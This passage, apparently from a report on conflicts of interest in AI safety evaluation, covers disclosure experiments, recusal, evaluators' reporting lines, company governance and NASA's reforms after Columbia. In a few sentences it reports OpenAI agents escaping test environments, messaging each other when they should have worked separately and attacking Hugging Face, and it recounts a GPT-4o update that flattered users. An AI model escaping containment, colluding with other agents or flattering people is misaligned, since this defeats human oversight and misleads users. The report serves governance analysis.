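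Publishing the conflict informs everyone, including people whom no committee represents, but it does not obtain their consent. A customer who reads in a system card that the lead tester owned shares in the company can stop using the model if there is an alternative, but a bystander whose hospital suffers a cyberattack aided by the model has no way to refuse that risk.

The remaining option is to allow no waiver. Kalkar and colleagues support a rule that anyone who holds shares directly in a company, or whose immediate family does, should be recused from evaluating it. New Jersey similarly bars public bodies from consenting to lawyers' conflicts. The main argument for a ban is that the people granting waivers would find it hardest to refuse in the week before a launch, when they would be under the most pressure. The main argument against it is the shortage of experts. If only two people can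 judge whether a model helps with virus design, and both own shares, a ban leaves the judgement to someone who may miss the danger.

Barring a conflicted evaluator is better than granting a waiver when a competent substitute exists, because recusal then delays the evaluation by a few days at most. When no substitute exists, a waiver is defensible if a board committee or regulator grants it in writing for one evaluation, the developer publishes it, and an outside evaluator repeats the tests that depend most on judgement. The developer's management should never be able to grant a waiver by itself.

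### What disclosure does to advice

Disclosure is the easiest and most popular response because everyone can carry on as before. However, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can make conflicted advice worse. They were testing the expectation, held by supporters of disclosure, that people will discount such advice. Cain's doctoral thesis of the same title gives the full design and a second experiment.

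In the first experiment, 147 students guessed the value of coins in six jars. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from about three feet away and received one adviser's written suggestion. The experimenters paid estimators for accuracy. They paid some advisers when the estimators guessed accurately and others when the estimators guessed high. Half of the conflicted advisers' suggestions came with a note in large bold type explaining how the adviser was paid.

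The students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought a guess closer to the truth by accident. To deal with this, the second experiment, which involved 261 people, used the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, on which advisers had better information. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and advisers wrote their disclosures by hand.

| Average | Jars: no conflict | Jars: hidden conflict | Jars: disclosed conflict | Houses: hidden conflict | Houses: disclosed conflict |
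|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | $18.16 | $18.16 | $18.16 | $190,384 | $190,384 |
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 | $203,205 | $203,939 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

With the jars, disclosure roughly doubled the amount by which conflicted advisers exaggerated their own private estimates, from $3.32 to $7.10. The estimators' average guess under disclosure was almost perfect only because high and low guesses offset each other, and their typical error rose from $5.14 to $6.69. Their pay fell, but the drop just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The results were clearer with the houses. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice significantly more,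 but the advisers had exaggerated so much more that the estimators still earned over a third less.

According to Cain, some of the advisers may exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount what they say, and others may feel free to exaggerate because they have given fair warning. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines both mechanisms further. The second mechanism is more worrying in AI evaluation. A tester whose shareholding appears in the system card may feel that readers have been warned, and worry less about the attack she didn't try. Readers would also find it harder to correct for this than for an inflated house price, because "we found no dangerous capability" contains no figure they could reduce.

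Disclosure can also put pressure on people to follow the advice they receive. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain asked people to choose between two lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other. Some advisers earned a reward only if the chooser took the worse one. According to Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, 52 per cent of choosers followed the bad advice when they did not know about the reward, and 81 per cent did when the adviser told them. Those who were told trusted the adviser less but did not want to deprive him of his reward. In a further experiment, 84 per cent complied when the adviser disclosed the conflict himself, and 52 per cent did when someone else disclosed it. Compliance also fell, from 88 to 50 per cent, when choosers could change their minds after the adviser had left.

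Someone reading a system card at home probably feels little of this pressure, but members of an internal review group may feel a lot, because they work with the tester and would have to question her report in front of her. They should therefore learn of any conflict from someone other than the tester, before the meeting, and discuss the report without her.

Some people take a disclosure as a sign of expertise. Sah and her colleagues studied more than 250 recorded consultations about early prostate cancer, in which some surgeons disclosed a bias towards surgery. Of the patients whose surgeons did so, 71 per cent later chose surgery, compared with 26 per cent of the others. These surgeons may have differed from the rest in other ways, and the gap was much smaller in a randomised experiment in which an actor played the surgeon (74 per cent against 65 per cent). A tester who discloses that she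 helped build a safeguard could likewise seem better qualified to judge it.

Outside the laboratory, disclosure has sometimes had little effect. In a trial with just over 1,900 patients, the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, sent some of them a letter before their appointments disclosing their doctor's financial relationships with industry, which were worth $20,000 or more. Afterwards, 57 per cent of the recipients knew of the relationship, but recipients trusted their doctors as much as the other patients did. Sah thinks this is partly because changing doctors is hard when you are ill. Readers of academic papers can easily doubt an author, and Chicago Booth's *Scholars’ Conflicts of Interest Matter* reports that disclosed conflicts cut their trust in economics papers by 30 per cent on average. A company that has built its products on one developer's model is probably more like the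 patients, because it would find switching hard.

Other researchers have found that disclosure improves advice when advisers can build a reputation (Koch and Schmidt), when investors can punish bad advice (Church and Kuang), and when professional norms put the client first (Sah). Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that lying was unrealistically easy to detect in these experiments. Koch and Schmidt's advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, so feedback often exposed anyone who went outside it. In Church and Kuang's experiment, the system automatically punished a bad adviser whenever an investor asked for sanctions. Cain is defending his own experiments, but the objection is strong for AI evaluation, because test logs rarely show why a tester gave up on an attack.

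*Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy) also found that mandatory disclosure can make advice worse, but suggests disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. That is less reassuring when evaluators compete for a developer's repeat business.

Disclosure works best when people can still avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, had advisers help others guess how many dots in a large grid were filled in. When advisers could not avoid the conflict, disclosure raised their average exaggeration from 29 dots to 92. The researchers then let advisers choose whether to accept a reward that created a conflict. Of those who would not have to disclose their choice, 63 per cent accepted it, compared with 33 per cent of those who would. With disclosure, 35 per cent of the people they advised came within ten dots of the right answer, compared with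 14 per cent without it. In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, 39 per cent accepted the conflict without disclosure and 16 per cent with it.

Before evaluators make outside investments, take consulting work or apply for other jobs, an AI company should announce that it will disclose these interests publicly. Some evaluators will decide that the extra income isn't worth the public disclosure. The announcement will do much less to reduce conflicts from company stock, because evaluators receive it as part of their pay and can't easily refuse it.

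### Matching the response to the conflict

The order of the steps matters, because a company that starts by asking for consent will usually get it. *Ohio R. Prof'l. Cond. 1.7* tells a lawyer to ask for consent only after identifying the clients, determining whether a conflict exists, checking whether the rules bar the work outright, and assessing whether she can serve everyone competently. An AI company should begin by writing down the judgement the evaluator has to make and who will rely on it. It should then ask whether she has an interest in the answer, and whether that is a kind of interest the company never waives. If she has an interest, the company should look for a competent substitute before considering a waiver. It should record the conflict whatever it decides, and publish those that affected a release.

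| Kind of conflict | Response | Who decides | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent and temporary, such as an application to a team with no model in testing | Record it and assign that team's next model to someone else in advance | Her manager | When the application closes |
| Latent and permanent, such as a product head's control of the testing budget between models | Move the budget before the next model arrives | Chief executive or board | When the budget has moved |
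| Actual and temporary, such as an application to the team whose model she is testing | Recusal, a screen, and a review of her work so far | Head of evaluations | When the application and the evaluation are both over |
| Actual and permanent, affecting one person, such as a safeguard she built | Recusal from testing that safeguard; she answers factual questions in writing | Head of evaluations | When the company replaces the safeguard |
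| Actual and permanent, affecting the whole team, such as stock in the company | Outside evaluators judge the results; any waiver is narrow and public | Board committee or regulator | When the company changes how it pays the team |

If the head of evaluations has the conflict, the board committee decides how to respond and chooses any replacement, who should not report to him during the evaluation. For anything outside these categories, the company can ask how much room for judgement the work leaves and how quickly someone else could take it over.

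### An application two weeks before a release decision

Suppose that Ines, a tester, starts testing on 22 February whether a new coding model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The company will decide on 19 March whether to release the model. On 3 March the head of the coding product mentions a vacancy on his team, and she tells him she is interested. She should report the conversation that day, but she doesn't report it until 5 March, when she applies for the job.

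On 5 March, she notifies the head of evaluations in writing. She names the job, gives the date of the first conversation, and lists the tests she has run and those still to do. He recuses her immediately, without asking the product head whether this is convenient, and informs the chair of the internal review group. By that evening, an administrator has removed her from the evaluation's chat channel and cut off her access to the model. She can still read her own files but not change them.

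On Monday 8 March, Ines hands over to Marek, a colleague who has no application open and does not report to her. She shows him how the test equipment works and lists the attacks she has tried and those she had planned. She does not tell him whether she expects the model to pass. A third colleague takes notes. When they finish, the administrator removes her remaining access, and Marek sends any later questions through the head of evaluations.

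Marek then reviews her work. He repeats everything since 3 March that depended on her judgement and samples the earlier work. He shouldn't start from the date of her application, because she was interested in the job before she applied. Where a program scored the answers, he only has to rerun the scoring. In her log for 4 March he finds that she gave up on one kind of attack after six attempts, although the plan allowed twenty, so he makes the other fourteen. He doesn't need to decide whether the vacancy influenced her decision to stop.

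On Wednesday 10 March Ines offers to withdraw her application if she can have the evaluation back. The head of evaluations should refuse, for much the same reason that courts don't let a lawyer drop a client to escape a conflict. Ines wanted the job a week ago and could apply again on 22 March.

Marek submits his report on Tuesday 16 March. The head of evaluations attaches a note explaining why the tester changed and what work Marek repeated. The review group reads both before it meets on 19 March, and Ines doesn't attend. If Marek still has tests to finish, the group should postpone the decision or treat that danger as untested. It should not use Ines's results to avoid a delay.

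The product team turns her down on Wednesday 24 March. Both the application and the evaluation are now over, so she can start on other models the next day. The company would be wise to keep her off that team's models for a few months, since she may resent the rejection or plan to try again. If the team hires her instead, she does no more testing of its models while she works out her notice. After she moves, she shouldn't tell her new colleagues about unpublished tests, because that could help them train a model to pass. The whole affair has taken about a week of Marek's time.

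### When there is nobody to take over

The company could handle Ines's application this easily because it had Marek. In some fields it may have only one employee who can tell a harmless answer from a dangerous one. A specialist from another developer might have the skill, but also an interest in delaying a rival's launch. An academic might need weeks to get secure access.

The company can then split the work. The conflicted expert builds the tests and explains the results, while someone without the conflict, and probably with less expertise, decides when to stop testing and what to conclude. This works better if they write down the plan beforehand. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that evaluators record their questions, methods and evidence before testing begins and justify any later change. A written plan leaves the expert less room to favour the developer, although she can still influence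 the result through the tests she proposes. An outsider should therefore repeat the most important tests, after the release if it can't be done sooner, and the company should be ready to withdraw the model.

Recusal can't help if everyone has the same conflict. In *United States v. Will* (1980), the US Supreme Court heard a dispute over federal judges' salaries, including its own members', under the rule of necessity, because no judge without an interest was available. An AI company whose testers all own its stock can't rely on this rule so easily, because it can usually hire someone who doesn't. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a panel of approved evaluators with no part in the original work should review contested findings, paid for from a reserve that neither the companies nor the original evaluators can block. A company could commission a similar review for any release its own team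 is too conflicted to judge.

Outside evaluators may have less obvious conflicts of interest. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' employees, who often have the same friends and similar ideas about which risks matter. People would not disclose these ties on a recusal form. Choosing reviewers from cybersecurity firms, hospitals or universities would help more than choosing a second group from the same circle, even if the newcomers took longer to learn how the model works.

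## Where internal evaluators report and what they can stop

When a whole testing team shares a conflict, such as reporting to a manager who is waiting for the launch, recusal can't help and the company has to change how it is organised. It must decide whom the evaluators report to, who pays for their tests, who sets how long the tests last and what counts as a pass, whether the evaluators can stop a release, and who hears their appeal if they are overruled.

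### Whom the evaluators report to

Testers who report to the product head hear about design changes at once, which is useful while engineers are still building the model. The arrangement is bad for tests that decide a release, because the product head also decides the testers' promotions. Reporting to the head of research is only a little better. She may have no revenue target, but she has spent a year on the model and wants it to succeed.

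The company can also put evaluators under a head of safety, a chief risk officer or a committee of the board. The further they are from the product team, the less pressure they face to pass the model. Opponents of separation reply that it leaves evaluators with less knowledge and influence. Engineers confide less in people who can delay their work, so evaluators may not hear that a late round of training changed the model's behaviour. They also have less influence when their reports go to executives who barely know them. Good researchers may also refuse to join a team that looks like a compliance department.

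This is a strong argument about where evaluators should sit but a weaker one about who should manage them, because an evaluator can attend the engineers' meetings and read their code while someone outside the engineering team decides her promotion. The risk that evaluators lose influence is harder to address, and friendly relations with the engineers won't remove it if evaluators have no power to stop anything.

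Staff who are close to the work may not act on what they see, either. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring, recounts the weeks before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. As early as May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages when they should have been working separately, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". They may have lacked a colleague whose job was to treat an unexplained result as a reason to stop.

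OpenAI's reporting lines are in dispute. In December 2025 it was seeking a head of preparedness to lead its work on severe risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). The Financial Times then reported that the company had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this, telling Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, that its leads for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In both accounts, senior specialists are in charge of separate subjects. Specialists probably judge their own subjects better, but someone still has to assess the risks in combination, which on OpenAI's account would be Jain's job. A model that is fairly good at both hacking and AI research may be more dangerous than either result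 suggests.

### Who pays for the tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, makes the chief executive or someone he designates responsible for resourcing the work. The chief executive is the natural choice because he can compare the value of more testing with everything else the company could buy. But he also gains from a quick release, and a small budget limits what the evaluators can find. A product head who controlled the budget would have the same power to limit testing and would see less of the company's other needs.

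Computing power matters as much as money. Evaluators may have to run a model thousands of times, on chips that could otherwise train the next model or serve customers. Safeguards also use chips. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring OpenAI introduced after the attack has a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. An executive who is short of capacity can leave a test in the queue until the launch date instead of cancelling it.

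A company could set the evaluators' computing allowance a year ahead, as a fixed share of the computing power it uses for training, and let only the board reduce it. That share will sometimes be too small, because nobody can predict which model will behave strangely. The head of evaluations also needs a reserve she can use without asking a product team.

### How long the tests last

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o, which it launched that May, into about a week. Some employees said colleagues had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

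The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (April 2025) that staff and outside groups had days for evaluations that once took months, and that some testers of the o3 model had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities emerged only after two months of testing. OpenAI answered that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and its head of safety systems said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Former staff also complained that OpenAI tested earlier versions of its models than the ones it released. OpenAI said the versions were basically identical.

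OpenAI gave a more favourable figure in a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety. It said that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to the model before release was more than two weeks, and that outside assessors of o3 had received early checkpoints and the final launch candidate. Both this and the newspaper's account can be true, since one evaluator may have had more than two weeks while others had a few days.

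Automation works well for tests that a program can run and score overnight, but poorly for the work that took two months on GPT-4, where people had to think of something nobody had tried. The reports rest largely on unnamed sources, and none shows that OpenAI missed a particular danger by hurrying, but they do show why the launch team shouldn't control the testing schedule. The head of evaluations could set a minimum number of days for each kind of test, counted from the day her team receives a nearly final model. A product team that wanted an earlier launch would then have to deliver the model earlier. If engineers changed the model substantially during testing, the count would restart for the tests the change could affect.

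### What counts as a pass

OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. A model that crosses one may have reached a dangerous capability, but the company's internal review group also weighs other evidence before deciding. Some discretion is necessary because a test may contain errors, or a model may fail it for reasons unrelated to its ability. But a team hoping to launch will look much harder for errors in a bad result than in a good one.

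The framework allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if it can confirm that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. The review group recommends changes to the framework and the chief executive or his delegate decides on them, so the person who decides whether a model may be released also controls the standard it has to meet.

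Because the standard wasn't ready, OpenAI had to set the requirements for Astra when the model was already finished. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, the higher of the framework's two thresholds. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed Astra at that level for cybersecurity. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had still not added the safeguards for such a model to the framework, and accuses the company of improvising them. OpenAI did react to the danger. It had announced in August that it would revise the framework, and it paused some of its training and testing while it strengthened its controls.

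Evaluators should state the pass mark in the plan they write before testing begins. They can make it stricter later if they learn something new. Anyone who wants to relax it after seeing the results should need a board committee's approval and a written reason.

### Advice or a veto

OpenAI's internal review group, the Safety Advisory Group, can only give advice. Leadership can also decide without it, because under OpenAI's framework the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The chief executive or his delegate chooses the group's chair and appoints its members for one-year terms, so a member who wants a second term has a reason to object only in the worst cases.

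There are good reasons not to give evaluators a veto. If one person makes the decision, everyone knows whom to blame. Evaluators with a veto might refuse too often, because they would answer for disasters but get no credit for useful products. A company that feared its evaluators would also take more care to appoint compliant ones. But evaluators who can only advise tend to be overruled when their evidence is hard to measure and the opposing evidence is numerical.

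In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o that was too eager to please. It flattered people, and it could also encourage their anger or support an impulsive decision. The cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, combined with other changes. Before the launch, the update did well in the standard evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery that could have confirmed their suspicion.

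*Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on 2 May 2025, describes its decision to launch an update that had scored well but had given a few testers misgivings. OpenAI could hold the update back because of those misgivings or trust users' reactions. It chose to launch, completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, and began to withdraw the update the following Monday. The company later called the launch the wrong decision.

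The users' reactions were close to a commercial measure, because people come back to a product they like, though OpenAI did not say that anyone was thinking about revenue. The reactions were also bad evidence of whether something was wrong with the model, since many users like being flattered. The testers' unease was a reason to spend a few more days finding out what was wrong, even if they were mistaken about the cause, but they had no power to insist on the delay. OpenAI later promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good.

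A temporary hold would give evaluators enough power for such cases while leaving the final decision to the chief executive. The head of evaluations could stop a release for, say, ten working days by naming the danger and the test that would settle whether it is real. After that, the chief executive could release the model only by signing a written decision that answers the objection, with a copy to the board.

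### Who hears an appeal

An evaluator who appeals to the chief executive is usually appealing to the person who made the decision. A board committee is better placed to hear the appeal because its members can remove the chief executive. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee, which is made up of directors, can request reports, and the full board can reverse a release decision.

Most directors are part-time and few can read a test log, so they need staff or advisers who don't work for the chief executive. Management otherwise chooses what directors see, so an appeal has to go straight from the head of evaluations to the committee, and the company must not release the model until the committee answers. An evaluator who has to appeal through her own manager may decide it isn't worth the risk to her job. At OpenAI, any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework. Employees can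 also ask for a summary of the test results, with limits for sensitive information, so a junior tester can find out whether her finding reached the people who decided.

The committee should also hear from product heads, but only on the same written evidence. Otherwise, even if the evaluators persuade the review group, a product head may get the decision reversed in a private conversation the evaluators never hear about.

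### The three lines model

Banks commonly divide these duties under the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors publishes. The operating units are the first line, because they take the risks and have to control them. Risk and compliance staff are the second line, and they advise and challenge the operating units and monitor risk limits. Internal audit, the third line, reports to the board and checks whether the other two are doing their work.

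In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett suggested how AI developers could adopt the three-lines model. Research and product teams would be in the first line, risk management and compliance in the second, and internal audit in the third. Schuett argued that the model could reveal risks that nobody is responsible for, make risk management more effective, and help directors oversee executives.

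Safety evaluators can belong to either of the first two lines, depending on the task. An engineer who attacks her own safeguard to improve it is doing first-line work. The person who decides whether it is strong enough for a release is doing second-line work, and shouldn't report to the engineer's manager. An internal auditor would choose a past release and check whether the team ran every test in its plan, whether anyone changed the pass mark, and whether the chief executive saw the objections before he signed. She wouldn't normally test the model. Few auditors could tell whether a biology test was any good, so she would need help from an expert who had no part in that release.

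The model has a mixed reputation in banking, where many firms had three lines before the financial crisis of 2008. In *The "Four Lines of Defence Model" for Financial Institutions* (2015), Arndorfer and Minto attribute its failures partly to second lines that lacked independence and skill, and propose outside auditors and supervisors as a fourth line. Their criticism applies well to AI companies, because a risk team that reports to the head of product is part of the first line, whatever it is called, and a team that can't follow the research will approve work it doesn't understand.

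The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with EU law, divides responsibility in a similar way. Under its safety and security chapter of July 2025, signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the rest works. Oversight goes to a supervisory board or another independent body. Ownership can go to executives such as the head of research. The executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also run the core business that may create the risk, such as research or product development. This is close to what the three lines model would suggest, with a firmer rule against giving one executive both jobs. Companies must also give the people responsible adequate staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic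 and Google have signed the code, and Meta has refused.

OpenAI responded to the code in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. The directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in the EU, oversee systemic risk for European purposes. For the details of release decisions, the document refers to the *Preparedness Framework*, under which the American company's chief executive or his delegate decides. The Irish board may be able to keep a model out of Europe, but it is hard to see how it could control a model's training or internal use in California.

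### Who makes the final decision at four companies

| Company and document | Who reviews the evidence | Who decides | Who can overrule the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, framework of April 2025 and agreements of October 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or his delegate | The board; the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release |
| Anthropic, policy of 2025 | Staff who write and comment on the capability and safeguard reports | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together | The board |
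| Google DeepMind, framework of February 2025 | Councils of senior staff | No individual named | Not stated |
| Meta, framework of February 2025 | Research and product teams, with reviewers from other fields | A leadership team | Not stated |

OpenAI's committee has become more powerful than the framework alone suggests. OpenAI (2025) described it as able to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, and the restructuring agreements later that year confirmed that it can halt one. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, credits the committee with the final decision on new models. In practice, the chief executive or his delegate appears to decide first, and the committee can then block the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that a model needs a safety review before it moves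 from research to internal use and another before public release. It adds that these determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, but this wording leaves open who decides when to consult the group.

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on catastrophic risk, the chief executive needed the Responsible Scaling Officer's agreement to release a model. The officer also oversaw the resources for the policy and received reports of breaches. The two had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust of a decision to release a model before going ahead. The trust's members hold no shares in Anthropic, and the company designed the trust to choose a majority of the directors. The officer's agreement is a real check if the officer is free to refuse. In 2024, however, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science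 officer, who had helped to build the company and its models.

The trust is a weaker check than it first appears. In October, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for a sale of shares. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders will largely run the company through a special class of share and, together with the employees, can overrule the trust. The trust would take control once enough founders had left. Public shareholders will have no say in how the company is run, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). This protects the founders from investors who want faster releases, but it also means that few people outside the company can stop the founders if they move too fast.

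When a Google model reached a warning level under the 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*, a plan for dealing with the risk went to one or more councils, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the laboratory, led the first, and the chief operating officer co-chaired the second. People in these positions know enough to ask good questions, but a chief operating officer also has to keep launches on time. The framework did not identify who makes the final decision, so an outsider can't tell whether a council's objection would stop a release.

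Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* let "a leadership team" decide whether to ask for more tests, require further safeguards or approve the model. Meta also committed to stopping development if a model reached its critical threshold and it could not reduce the risk. It did not explain how an evaluator could appeal against the leadership team's view that a model was not yet close to that threshold.

### What OpenAI promised two states

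In October 2025 OpenAI completed the restructuring of its business into a public benefit corporation, which pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. A nonprofit foundation controls the corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have opposed the plan, obtained 20 commitments in return for their consent. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) claimed that these commitments would ensure the company prioritised safety.

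The main safety term requires the corporation's directors, when deciding matters of safety or security, to consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee became a committee of the nonprofit's board, with a contractual right to approve the corporation's actions on safety. It can require safeguards and halt a release. Its chair may observe the corporation's board meetings but may not sit on that board. The corporation must provide staff and resources to the nonprofit free of charge. Within a year, a second director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board.

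There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Its chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain calls this encouraging but notes that the public doesn't know which models were delayed or why.

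The coalition was less encouraged by the rest of the first year. In its September report it rated three commitments "potentially noncompliant": the duty to consider only the mission, the duty to provide resources, and the requirement that most of the corporation's directors be independent. It found no public evidence that the nonprofit had dedicated staff to help the committee, although the nonprofit had hired people to make grants. It also couldn't establish whether anyone had told the committee about the escapes from test environments that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. The coalition saw this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders did not take the nonprofit's supervision seriously.

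The coalition opposed the restructuring and calls it a major loss for the public, so it already has a settled view of OpenAI. Much of its case also rests on missing information, and it rated no commitment simply as breached. But a part-time committee without staff would struggle to supervise a company that trains and tests models every day. OpenAI could answer the most important questions by publishing the committee's contract, the size of its staff, and when the committee learned of each incident.

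OpenAI has since acted on one of the complaints. On 9 September Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who now advises the American government on AI, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. He sits only on the nonprofit's board, as the agreement requires. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that the world should judge the company by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. His appointment gives the committee a member who can read the technical evidence for himself, but it does not give him a staff.

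### Executives and directors with interests of their own

At most companies the chief executive is responsible for both revenue and safety. Someone has to balance the two, and only the chief executive can see everything the company would lose by a delay and everything the delay might prevent. Without such a person, the safety and product staff could fight over each release until they were exhausted, so a company can't sensibly remove the conflict at the top by creating a second chief executive for safety. But it can let other people make the smaller decisions that shape the chief executive's choice, including the testing budget, the pass mark and the membership of the review group.

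OpenAI's directors and executives also have interests outside the company. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' assessment published a year after the restructuring, puts Altman's stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. One of them is the chip maker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreements with the states. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the director Adam D'Angelo also held Cerebras shares. A chip supplier gains when OpenAI trains and sells more models, so a long pause for safety could reduce the value of these holdings.

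Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten people then on the nonprofit's board as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds customer-service chatbots on OpenAI's models. D'Angelo runs Quora, another large customer. David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, who joined in July 2026, lead financial companies that buy OpenAI's services. All four also sit on the corporation's board, as did every nonprofit director except Kolter at the time.

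As a customer, a bank wants the best model early, but it would also suffer badly if criminals used that model to break into banks. Sierra's interest is simpler because better models improve its chatbots. None of these ties shows that a director voted wrongly. Under the agreements, the corporation's board decides whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence, so directors with similar ties judge one another.

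A director whose company is waiting for a model shouldn't vote on whether it is safe. With so many ties, this rule might leave few members of the full board able to vote, which strengthens the case for a committee of directors without such ties. None of its members could be a customer, supplier or investor in the sector, and all would need to serve only on the nonprofit's board. After Christiano's appointment, two of the 11 directors met the second condition.

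### What NASA changed after Columbia

NASA offers the best outside comparison because it has tried several answers to the same questions. In January 2003, a piece of foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers asked for military images of the wing to check for damage, but managers did not pursue the requests. On 1 February, the shuttle broke up on its way home, killing all seven astronauts.

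The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report* (2003) blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam. Shuttle programme managers were responsible for cost, schedule and safety at once, and the safety staff depended on the programme for money. Foam had fallen off on earlier flights without disaster, so managers came to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe. The testers who felt that something was off about GPT-4o were in the same position, though with far less at stake.

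The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would control the technical requirements and be the only body able to grant exceptions to them. The authority would decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. An equivalent body in an AI company would control the pass marks and its own budget, and a product head could not persuade it to set aside an unfavorable result.

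NASA created the authority under its chief engineer, who delegated his powers to senior specialists. The agency then ran into the problem that opponents of separation describe, so in 2006 it moved much of the work to its field centres, nearer to the engineers who designed and maintained the hardware. It kept the specialists outside the programme's chain of command.

The arrangement was soon tested. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam might still break away from one part of the tank. They did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, explained his reasons in public and launched in July. Discovery returned safely, but that doesn't prove he was right, just as earlier flights hadn't proved that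 falling foam was harmless. Still, the two officials could vote no without losing their posts, and it was clear that Griffin had accepted the risk.

AI companies can copy NASA's separate funding, control of exceptions and recorded dissent more easily than its technical standards. NASA's engineers could calculate how much force a wing panel would bear, but AI evaluators often have no agreed measure of danger to enforce. Developers also update their models much more often than NASA launched shuttles, so they would have to reserve the full procedure for new models and changes that could add a dangerous capability.

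NASA's management rules also require that when a decision leaves a risk to human life, both the technical authority and the people who will take the risk (or their representative) agree to it. This requirement is harder to copy. NASA could ask the astronauts before a shuttle flight, but an AI company would have the same difficulty as with waivers, because nobody can easily answer for the public.

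## Paying evaluators and handling their shares and career moves

Moving evaluators out of the product head's reporting line changes who decides their pay, but the leading developers would still pay them largely in stock.

### How pay ties a tester to a launch

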